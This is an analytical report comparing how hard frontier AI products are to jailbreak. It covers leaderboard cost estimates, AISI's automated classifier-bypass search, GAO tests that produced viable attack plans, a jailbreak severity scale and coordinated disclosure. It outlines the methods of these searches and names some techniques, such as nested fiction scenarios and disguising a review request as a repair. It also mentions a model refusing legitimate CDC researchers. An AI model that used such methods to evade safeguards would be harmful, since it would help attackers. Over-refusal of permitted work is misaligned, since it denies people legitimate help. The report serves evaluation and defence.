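*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a jailbreak fails in all ten attempts on a model, its true success rate could plausibly still be as high as about 26%. After 100 failures the limit is about 3%, and getting it down to 1% takes 299. The true rate may be zero, but even a 3% rate would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

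The attempts also have to be independent, and often they aren't. If a finder sends ten slight variations of one prompt and B's classifier detects a phrase they all contain, the ten failures provide little more evidence than a single failure, which by the same formula rules out only success rates above 95%.

In the half of Uchibeke's experiment where a separate check approved or blocked each payment, no forbidden payment got through in 69,297 trials. If those trials were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.0043%. But they came from 790 sessions, in which the same people repeatedly tried related ideas. Counting sessions instead of trials gives a limit of 0.38%, almost 90 times higher.

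Failures with the original prompt, however many, are little evidence that a reworked prompt would also fail. A finder whose prompt has failed 299 times on B's model can fairly tell B that the prompt almost never works on it. To make the same claim about the technique, the finder would have to build new versions of the attack for B's model and test those as well.

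## How far developers differ when the same attacks are tried on their products

Skilled testers can break most frontier products, but some cost far more to break than others. In the best comparison so far, Timm and colleagues spent an average of $58 to find each universal jailbreak on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their method would cost more than $14,000. They tested the products that companies sell, including any classifiers around the model.

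### How the search worked

The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests in each field ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives. The other half state a harmful aim openly.

They then built attacks from their 67 techniques. Each attack uses one of 23 ways to present the request, plus optional extras such as a persona for the model, a disguise for the wording or a scripted follow-up message. These parts can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

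Trying all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests and four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts, so the researchers narrowed the attacks down in three rounds:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests from each field. An attack went through in that field if it succeeded on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests from the same field and kept those that succeeded on at least 12.
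3. They tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the field and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 54, or 75%.

The first round used 240,000 prompts and probably screened out few effective attacks, since an attack that works 75% of the time would pass it about 97% of the time. In that round, the researchers ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level and the other two models at a high one. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so these settings did not favor Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best.

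| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 hand-built attacks | Average spend per universal jailbreak (random search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The tester's experience made a great difference. The tester had not tailored the hand-built attacks to any model, yet 77% of them were universal on Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. The hand-built attacks did best in the fields where random attacks already worked, so the tester seems to have exploited the same weak points more efficiently. Some techniques helped on both Grok and Gemini in every field, while others helped only in some cases.

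### From a count to a price

The average spend is what the researchers paid to use a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found on it. It implies a bill of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would then stop searching, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what that attacker would spend:

cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × *n* × *r*

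Here *c* is the price of one attempt. The attacker first tries each attack on eight requests, and *s* is the share of attacks that do well enough to continue. Those are tried on 95 more requests, and the total of 103 is enough to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one. The attacker expects to try *n* attacks before finding a universal one. The factor *r* corrects for near-duplicates. If ten successful attacks are all versions of one idea, the attacker has fewer independent chances of success, and *r* rises above 1.

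As a hypothetical example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of attacks pass the first check, and one attack in 50 is universal. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per attack, or 875 for 50 attacks, and spends about $44. If the working attacks overlap enough that *r* is 2, the cost doubles to about $88.

The next table gives the estimates for the two weaker products. It also shows how many of the technical requests each product blocked before the model began to answer, when the researchers used no jailbreak.

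| Field | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 3% |
| Biological | none found | 81% | none found | 97% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 3% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

An attacker who skipped the eight-request check would spend roughly five to eleven times as much. The dollar figures depend a lot on assumptions like this one, but Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest at every setting the researchers tried.

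The two ways of measuring cost can identify different fields as a product's weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyberattacks as Grok's cheapest field by average spend, at $24. But in the estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four fields in which Grok failed. The likely reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on a few ideas, which lowers the average without giving an attacker many separate ways in.

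The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a minimum that mostly reflects how long the researchers searched. They found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random attacks, which is still compatible with a rate of about three per thousand, and they calculated what an attacker would spend at that rate. They give the same minimum, $14,200, for every field in which they found nothing, including biology on Grok. The figure therefore can't show whether Anthropic's product is harder to break than OpenAI's.

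FAR.AI's headline spread of "over a hundredfold" compares Grok's $58 average with this minimum, but the two numbers come from different calculations. When the second calculation is used for every model, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok, depending on the field, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini. All these prices cover only what someone who already has FAR.AI's tools would spend on using the models, so they are better for comparing products than for estimating an attacker's budget.

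### Why biology came out differently

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four products. Biology was also the only field where Grok and Gemini blocked most requests sent without a jailbreak before the model began to answer, which suggests that both companies run a separate filter for biology. Other defences can also work, since GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only 3% of the technical chemistry requests before the model began to answer, yet no attack was universal against it in chemistry either.

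The automated graders may explain part of the result, because they missed about a third of real jailbreaks in biology, more than in any other field. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, too low to count as universal. But the misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the researchers found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

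On Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks in biology fell to zero. This is good evidence that SpaceXAI strengthened its biology safeguards, because the same graders assessed both versions. In the other four fields, the new version had about as many universal jailbreaks as the old one, or more. A product can therefore be well protected in one field and still be easy to jailbreak in another.

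### What the leaderboard cannot show

A zero on the leaderboard means only that 1,500 fixed attacks failed. The researchers expect the adaptive methods they left out to work better on the strongest products. They also tested only chat. According to OpenAI's analysis, serious help with a cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of turns, and a jailbreak has to keep working throughout.

The choice of requests matters most for the dispute over Fable 5. The researchers deliberately avoided technical requests with a plausible innocent purpose. Amazon's request to repair some code had an obvious innocent purpose, so a product could resist every attack on the leaderboard and still have the weakness Amazon reported. The timing also limits the comparison, because FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The closest thing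 to a test of Anthropic's earlier safeguards is the result for Claude Opus 4.8. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in that model when it tested it two weeks earlier.

The leaderboard also doesn't measure how often a product refuses harmless requests, so a product that refused everything would come top. Fable 5 blocked all 360 bare requests before answering, but a filter this strict may also stop people with good reasons to ask. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

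FAR.AI's work for the industry might also affect the ranking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, write that it tests models for many frontier developers before release. A developer that has hired FAR.AI may already have blocked some of its favourite techniques, and would then look stronger here than against testers it hadn't worked with. This probably explains little of a gap between zero and hundreds, especially as most of the techniques came from public sources.

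The July prices apply only to the model versions FAR.AI tested, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as models come out.

### The UK institute's record

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the adaptive methods that FAR.AI left out. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an AISI paper, states that the institute's red team has jailbroken every model it tested over two years. The work required differs greatly between developers. In December 2025 Davies, who leads this testing, said that his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some developers and about five hours for others.

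He thinks the difference comes mainly from how much effort companies put into safeguards. In a public contest that AISI ran with the security firm Grey Swan AI, more capable models were slightly harder to break, but capability explained only about a tenth of the variation. A company therefore can't count on its next model being safer just because it is more capable.

Boundary point jailbreaking, the method named in the title of AISI's report, affected two companies to different degrees. It is an automated search that needs no feedback except whether a classifier blocked each attempt. It starts with easy cases and moves on to harder ones as the attack improves. It produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screened requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.

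AISI graded the answers by how many of the specific technical details they contained. On biology questions that the search had not used, the average score was 25.5% against Anthropic's system and 75.6% against OpenAI's. Basic changes to the prompts raised the score against Anthropic's system to 68%. The method had to search for a way past each classifier separately, so its success against both doesn't show that they shared a flaw.

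AISI's searches cost about $330 for Anthropic's system and $210 for OpenAI's. These prices aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's $14,000 minimum for the same two companies, because they measure different things. FAR.AI's minimum is for an attacker who uses fixed attacks from FAR.AI's collection against newer products. AISI's prices cover only the queries, not the months of research behind them. AISI says that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method, even with its help.

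The companies had also agreed not to suspend AISI's accounts, and it sent 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system and 800,000 to OpenAI's. An ordinary user who kept setting off a classifier would probably lose the account long before sending that many. AISI therefore recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a better classifier that judges each request alone may not stop the search. Both companies have since added defences against it.

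### The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol

Barton-Cooper and Gleave did not name who found the universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, but they very probably meant AISI. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, AISI tested the safeguards over several rounds and reported the jailbreaks it found so that OpenAI could improve the system before the next round. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

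OpenAI published this account on July 9, so if AISI's jailbreak is the one they meant, it came before FAR.AI's test. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. That gives another reason, besides the use of fixed attacks, that FAR.AI found nothing a few days later. AISI expects that more testing would turn up similar jailbreaks.

AISI had more help than a criminal would. It could read OpenAI's exact policy wording and the reasoning of the AI system that judges whether an answer is dangerous, and it could see the classifiers' verdicts as it worked. An outsider would have to infer all of this from blocked answers. AISI's quick success is therefore better evidence that the safeguards can be bypassed than of how long an ordinary attacker would take to do it.

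OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. With the best attack from that search, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks with the same attack.

OpenAI's safeguards seem to work less well for cybersecurity than for biology. On deliberately difficult test cases, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity ones. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The reward is a rough sign that OpenAI expects such a jailbreak to be hard to find, though it also reflects how much the company wants to hear about one first.

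### The four platforms that GAO tested

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, then the four most used AI platforms. They had no special access. GAO described the tests in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), dated October 16. News stories such as Gliha and Freeman's *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026) brought the report to a wider public in November.

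GAO tested four platforms, randomly assigning two to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced a plan with specific locations in less than 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO's staff got past them with common techniques. The staff then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them viable.

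GAO also interviewed officials from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. They generally said that their companies would keep improving the safety of their platforms.

The study is strong evidence that people can get past the safeguards of all four products, but weak evidence about how the products compare. GAO labels them A to D without saying which is which, and each faced only one of the two scenarios. The 12-hour limit hides any difference between a platform whose safeguards failed in 20 minutes and one whose safeguards lasted all day. GAO warns that the time needed depends on the topic and the user's experience. The tests probably predate Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

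Researchers at the technology company Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to The Next Web. Cisco also tested 15 closed models, and for eight of them the attack success rate differed by more than 15 percentage points between test conditions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A product's rank may therefore depend on how the tester talks to it. Cisco sells AI security products, which gives it some reason to stress how easily safeguards fail.

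### A common weakness with very different prices

Claude failed GAO's test, but Fable 5 passed FAR.AI's. The tests used different versions, and their criteria were also very different. GAO's staff needed only one usable plan and could change their approach after every refusal, while FAR.AI needed one fixed attack that worked on at least 54 of 72 requests. A product can therefore easily fail GAO's test and pass FAR.AI's.

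GPT-5.5 shows the same contrast. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was universal on it in the week of June 29, but AISI's experts had earlier found a universal attack in six hours. OpenAI's repairs between the two tests may explain some of the difference.

All the major developers seem to share a weakness to skilled people who keep adapting their attacks, but they differ in how well they resist widely known techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that other developers already have defences in their products against every weakness it found. When Grok fails against attacks that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist, the failure is therefore largely SpaceXAI's own, and the company can do something about it.

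Someone who reports a jailbreak could make this difference clear by saying how much work it took, whether the prompt needed adapting, and what share of requests it unlocked. Reporting only that the model was jailbroken doesn't distinguish one product from another, because nearly all of them can be. FAR.AI tested four products and found only two on which one fixed prompt, built from public techniques, worked on three quarters of cyberattack requests.

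The differences also affect how much fixing one product helps. Someone refused by one product can try another, so FAR.AI argues that public safety depends largely on the weakest product within reach. In July 2026, an attacker with FAR.AI's tools who gave up on Fable 5 could have spent an estimated $206 to find a universal jailbreak that got Grok to help with cyberattacks. Making Fable 5 even harder to jailbreak would have done little to stop that attacker, unless the attack needed abilities that Grok lacked.

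## Whether the same output means the same danger

A jailbreak is of little use to an attacker who can get the same answer from another product just by asking. Anthropic says this was true of the Fable 5 jailbreak, and its tests support that for the flaws in Amazon's report. The tests are much weaker evidence about harder tasks, where Fable 5 might have done things other models could not. Anthropic later drafted a severity scale that also compares a jailbreak with what attackers can already get. The scale suits a jailbreak that works on one company's model, but it can underrate one that works on several companies' models.

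### Anthropic's comparison

On June 30 Anthropic published the results of testing whether less capable models could reproduce what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Many of them, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could produce it. The company named eight: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the demonstration can't have required an exceptionally capable model.

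Anthropic had already said on June 12 that other public models could find the flaws "without requiring a bypass", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). If that is right, the result shows that other models can produce equivalent output, not that the jailbreak transfers to them.

The answer depends on which request Anthropic sent to the other models. Fable 5 had refused to review Amazon's code for security issues but agreed to fix it. If the other models answered the review request, they had no safeguard against it. If Anthropic sent them only the repair request, some might also have refused a review, in which case the same trick worked on several companies' products. The June 12 statement suggests they answered directly, but Anthropic did not publish its prompts.

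It also did not publish how many attempts each model needed, how many false alarms each raised, or whether the testers told the models where to look. These details could change the result a lot. Suppose Fable 5 finds a flaw in 19 attempts out of 20 and a rival finds it in one out of 20. Both "could identify" the flaw, but an attacker using the rival would need 20 attempts on average and would have to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones.

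The tasks were also easy. Amazon's researchers used only catalogued and planted flaws, and Katie Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that their report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. A catalogued flaw may have been in a model's training data, in which case finding it takes more recall than skill. A test that every model passes also can't show which model is best. Anthropic's comparison is therefore good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weak evidence about what the technique would have produced from harder code.

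CAISI's tests don't settle this, since Anthropic describes them as tests of Fable 5's safeguards and doesn't mention CAISI repeating the comparison. Several outside studies come close to the question but measure something else:

- Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, counted how many jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, which pays researchers for such findings, still worked on new Claude models. The number fell from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though the shutdown cut the last test short. This suggests that Fable 5's safeguards were much better than its predecessors', but not how dangerous the remaining 11 were.
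- *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. It counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. All three of its targets, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, are Anthropic models.
- Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*, judged the jailbreaks that the UK's AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 to be at least as severe as the one behind the controls on Fable 5. But the institute and Amazon used different tasks, so this remains a judgement and not a measurement.

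### A fair test

A fair test would give the suspect model and its rivals the same tasks, with and without the jailbreak. The table shows what the possible results would mean for a single task, where "Yes" means the model completed it.

| Suspect model, direct request | Suspect model, jailbreak | Rival, direct request | Rival, jailbreak | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Either | Equivalent output: the jailbreak adds little |
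| No | Yes | No | Yes | Cross-developer jailbreak: both companies have something to fix |
| No | Yes | No | No | Only the suspect model gives the attacker something new |
| No | No | Either | Either | The jailbreak doesn't unlock this task |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Either | No safeguard blocked the task, so there was nothing to bypass |

If Anthropic's account is complete, the tasks in Amazon's report belong in the first row. The officials who imposed the controls evidently feared the case in the third row, where a bypass gives users access to abilities that no rival model has.

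If the rival model doesn't produce the same output, testers should record whether it refused or tried and failed. If it refused, a reworked prompt might still succeed. If it tried and got the answer wrong, no jailbreak would help, and the suspect model is more capable.

The same jailbreak can also give different results for different tasks. A request to repair code might produce the first pattern with a simple flaw and the third with a subtle one, so the test needs tasks of increasing difficulty. Anthropic has described a benchmark that would help, ExploitBench, which divides exploit development into 16 abilities in five tiers and uses a program to check whether the model has achieved each one. Many earlier benchmarks required only a proof of concept, which doesn't show that an attacker could do any harm with the bug. Two models that produce the same proof of concept might differ in many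 of the 16 abilities.

Rates are more informative than a yes or no. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers set 100 hard tasks:

| | Direct request | With the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 5 | 60 |
| Best rival | 15 | 55 |

Attackers could already complete 15 tasks by asking the rival model, so jailbreaking the suspect model lets them complete another 45. But if they have also jailbroken the rival, the suspect model adds only 5. Someone has to decide which figure to call the capability gain.

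FAR.AI's tests, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, measure how easily four developers' safeguards fail but not how much an attacker gains when they do. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and try them on models across the industry. If those agencies also sent each model the direct request, without the jailbreak, they could fill in the whole table.

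### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale it had been developing with partners to rate jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak's rating comes from its scores on four axes.

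| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
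| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at prompting AI models. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can operate might still give that person hacking abilities they lacked. False alarms lower the capability gain because the attacker has to supply the expert judgement that the model was supposed to replace. Anthropic's own comparison would therefore need the false-alarm figures that the company left out.

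If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. That level is a floor, so the assessor can raise it but not lower it. The draft gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- One output is serious enough to need a response on its own, such as an unknown and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
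- The developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak because it exploits a fundamental ability of the model.
- The jailbreak becomes materially more dangerous in combination with other unresolved findings.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives Anthropic's examples for both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a website's database, is CJS-0 because the same material appears in common tutorials.

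Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the seriousness of a jailbreak, as Anthropic suggests by calling the scale "logarithmic in spirit". A jailbreak with twice as many targets and twice as much gain would then be four times as serious, which adding points captures. But a sum also lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a secret, narrow and difficult technique that gives experts devastating new abilities scores 4 (4 + 0 + 0 + 0), while a public, broad and easy technique with a slight benefit scores 13 (1 + 4 + 4 + 4). Many officials would worry more about the first, so the power to raise a rating is essential to the scale.

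Amazon's technique would be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison is right, but perhaps Fable 5's safeguards should still have blocked the exploit demonstration. Anthropic's policy aims to block vulnerability finding only when other models could not find the same vulnerabilities, but it makes no such exception for exploit development. A safeguard can therefore fail even when the attacker gains nothing, so a report that calls the event a "jailbreak" without rating its severity leaves unclear how much it matters. The rating also depends on who assigns it, since developers often contest the severity of outsiders' findings, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out.

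### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate capability gain. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that Java programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a short line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021 and affected products from many companies.

In two of Anthropic's three examples, a jailbroken AI model discovers Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool or model can, so the capability gain is high. If the technique works only for this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, which keeps the total down, but the assessor could raise the rating because the flaw is new, critical and present in widely used software.

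In the third example, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0. The rating would be the same even if the prompt were public and worked on the first try. The model does the same thing in all three examples, but the tools available to everyone else have changed.

A CJS rating therefore needs a date, and it can fall without anyone fixing the jailbreak. The zero applies to finding Log4Shell, but the same technique might uncover an equally serious flaw that nobody knows about yet. Researchers who test a jailbreak only on old flaws will find little or no capability gain, however dangerous the jailbreak is. Amazon's test was likely to produce a low rating for this reason, regardless of what Fable 5 could have done with unfamiliar code.

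### Rating a jailbreak that several developers share

The draft scale has a further problem with cross-developer jailbreaks. This is an inference from the draft's wording, not a criticism from a published source.

Breadth covers targets, tasks and attack types. A technique gets the same breadth score whether it works on one developer's models or five developers', and no other axis measures how many developers are affected. Discoverability might still rise a little, because more people are likely to stumble on a technique that works everywhere.

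Capability gain could even fall when a jailbreak works on several models. Anthropic measures it against widely available tools, including other AI models, but doesn't say whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as one. In the invented test above, the jailbroken suspect model completes 60 tasks and the jailbroken rival 55. The suspect model's developer could say its jailbreak adds only five tasks to what attackers can get from the rival, and the rival's developer could say its jailbreak adds nothing, since attackers can get 60 from the suspect model. Each company would then rate the flaw as minor because the other has it too, although the shared technique has taken attackers from 15 tasks to 60.

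Repairs run into the same difficulty. Assume that the two models mostly complete the same tasks, so that attackers simply use the better one:

| Who fixes the jailbreak | Tasks attackers can still complete | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 0 |
| The rival only | 60 | 0 |
| The suspect model's developer only | 55 | 5 |
| Both | 15 | 45 |

Each company could reasonably give the repair a low priority because it would achieve little alone, but if both made the repair, they would remove three quarters of what attackers can do.

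A shared jailbreak also gives attackers more chances to avoid being caught. Suppose each developer's monitoring has an 80% chance of stopping an attack, and the developers don't share information. An attacker with one vulnerable product succeeds 20% of the time. With three, the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The danger more than doubles, but the score for breadth stays the same. If "several times more serious" means at least three times, this alone would not quite justify moving up a level, but it could be enough to move a borderline case.

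Anthropic's approach works well when rival models give the same output without a jailbreak. A company with limited staff should not spend weeks blocking something that customers can get from a competitor just by asking. Judging the danger by the number of developers whose models give the output would be a mistake in such cases, because nearly every capable model will repair code, and an ordinary answer doesn't become dangerous because several companies offer it.

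Still, CJS-0 means only that a jailbreak adds nothing to the capabilities attackers already have available, which could be extensive. If somebody released an open-weight model with all of Mythos's hacking abilities, a jailbreak that unlocked the same abilities in Fable 5 would drop to CJS-0, even though attackers would be much better equipped than before. The fixed bar that US officials set at Mythos would not change. Knowing what each jailbreak adds helps a company decide which one to fix first, but a government deciding how well to protect hospitals or power grids needs to know what attackers can do in total.

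The draft could deal with most of this by measuring capability gain against what attackers can do without jailbreaking any model. Assessors would then rate the technique on all 45 tasks and list the affected developers beside the rating. Anthropic's reasons for raising a rating are only examples, so an assessor could already add a level for a shared flaw. But scoring ends before that step if the capability gain is zero, and it's unclear from the draft whether the assessor may still raise the result.

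### Other scales and later versions

CNAS proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic published the CJS draft. It would rate how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many people could obtain the technique, and whether it keeps working through long conversations and tasks that a model carries out as an agent. CNAS calls this last property depth, and the CJS scale has no separate axis for it. Adding depth can take only a few days. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, which CNAS cites, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. None of CNAS's axes counts the affected developers either, but its proposal to test jailbreaks across the industry would identify them.

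0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that reflects how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, how flexible it is across subjects, and how dangerous its outputs are. This score would pick up a cross-developer jailbreak that the CJS scale misses. But it doesn't include capability gain, so a technique that works on every model could score high even if it only produces material that attackers already have. Using both scales would be more useful than using either alone.

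Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the CJS draft with the older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate flaws from 0 to 10. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's four axes, so the Forum may have built on the CJS draft. A scale from a body with several competing members has a better chance of wide adoption than one company's.

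CVSS doesn't add points for the number of affected products either. The software industry records that separately, by giving a flaw in a shared component one public identifier that every affected company can cite. Companies used Log4Shell's identifier, CVE-2021-44228, to tell customers which of their products contained the flaw.

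## Reporting a flaw that affects several developers

A finder whose jailbreak works on several companies' models should normally tell all the companies at about the same time and agree on one publication date with them. The software industry has long done this and calls it multi-party disclosure. AI developers do it far less reliably. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed reporting channels in August 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak, and the terms of their main programmes could stop a finder from warning anyone else.

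### How multi-party disclosure works

In her firm's blog, *Insights*, Moussouris traces the practice to a flaw that the researcher Dan Kaminsky found in the domain name system, which converts website names into network addresses. The flaw was in a design that many companies' products followed. In 2008 the main companies released their patches on the same day, so that no patch would reveal the flaw while other companies' customers were still exposed.

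CERT/CC's guide to disclosure and the guidelines from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, both cover flaws that affect many vendors. The standards body ISO has one standard on receiving and publishing reports (ISO/IEC 29147) and another on handling them inside a company (ISO/IEC 30111). All four documents were written for ordinary software, but most of the procedure would work for jailbreaks too.

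Suppose a university researcher finds that one way of disguising harmful requests gets past the safeguards of four developers, A, B, C and D. A, B and C run their models on their own servers, while D releases an open-weight model.

1. The researcher sends each model the bare request, to confirm that there is a safeguard to bypass. She then records which prompt worked on each model and how often.
2. She takes the results to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. She could write to the four developers herself, but a coordinator is used to finding the right contacts and doesn't compete with any of them.
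3. The coordinator checks the report, writes to all four developers on the same day and sets a publication date. CERT/CC's default is 45 days, whether or not a fix is ready. Each developer gets a description of the technique and the prompt that worked on its own model.
4. The developers reproduce the jailbreak, strengthen their safeguards and tell the coordinator how they are getting on. The researcher tests the new safeguards.
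5. On the agreed date, the coordinator publishes a notice that outlines the technique and gives the status of each product. The researcher can then publish her own account.

The coordinator writes to everyone on the same day because telling A first would put the others at risk. If A's staff leaked the jailbreak in the first week, B, C and D would learn of it at the same time as attackers. A could also use that week to fix its own model and then advertise it as safer than its rivals' models.

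If C ignores the report, the coordinator tries other contacts at the company and then publishes on schedule, listing C's status as unknown. Setting the date in advance gives C a reason to answer and stops a silent company from delaying the other three.

If somebody at B posts the prompt online on day 20, the coordinator immediately tells the other developers and brings the publication date forward. Developers that have already fixed their models are little affected, but any that haven't need a stopgap, such as a filter for the leaked wording, while they work on a better repair.

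Because its model is hosted, A has little reason to wait for B and C before protecting its users. If A improves its classifier on day 10, the change happens on A's own servers, and outsiders notice only that some prompts have stopped working. By contrast, when a company releases an early patch for ordinary software, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

D can release a safer version of its model, but it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded, and the jailbreak will keep working on those. A longer embargo wouldn't change that. The coordinator has to decide how much of the technique to publish, knowing that one of the four products will never be fully repaired.

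### The two jailbreaks in notice VU#667211

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handled a case of this kind in spring 2025. Its notice VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), covers one jailbreak reported by David Kuzsmar and another reported by Jacob Liddle. Kuzsmar's jailbreak places one fictional scenario inside another, and Liddle's starts by asking the model how it should not reply.

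The notice lists eight services as affected by the first jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. It lists all but Meta AI for the second. Both jailbreaks worked with "almost the exact same syntax" on different services, so both transferred in the strict sense.

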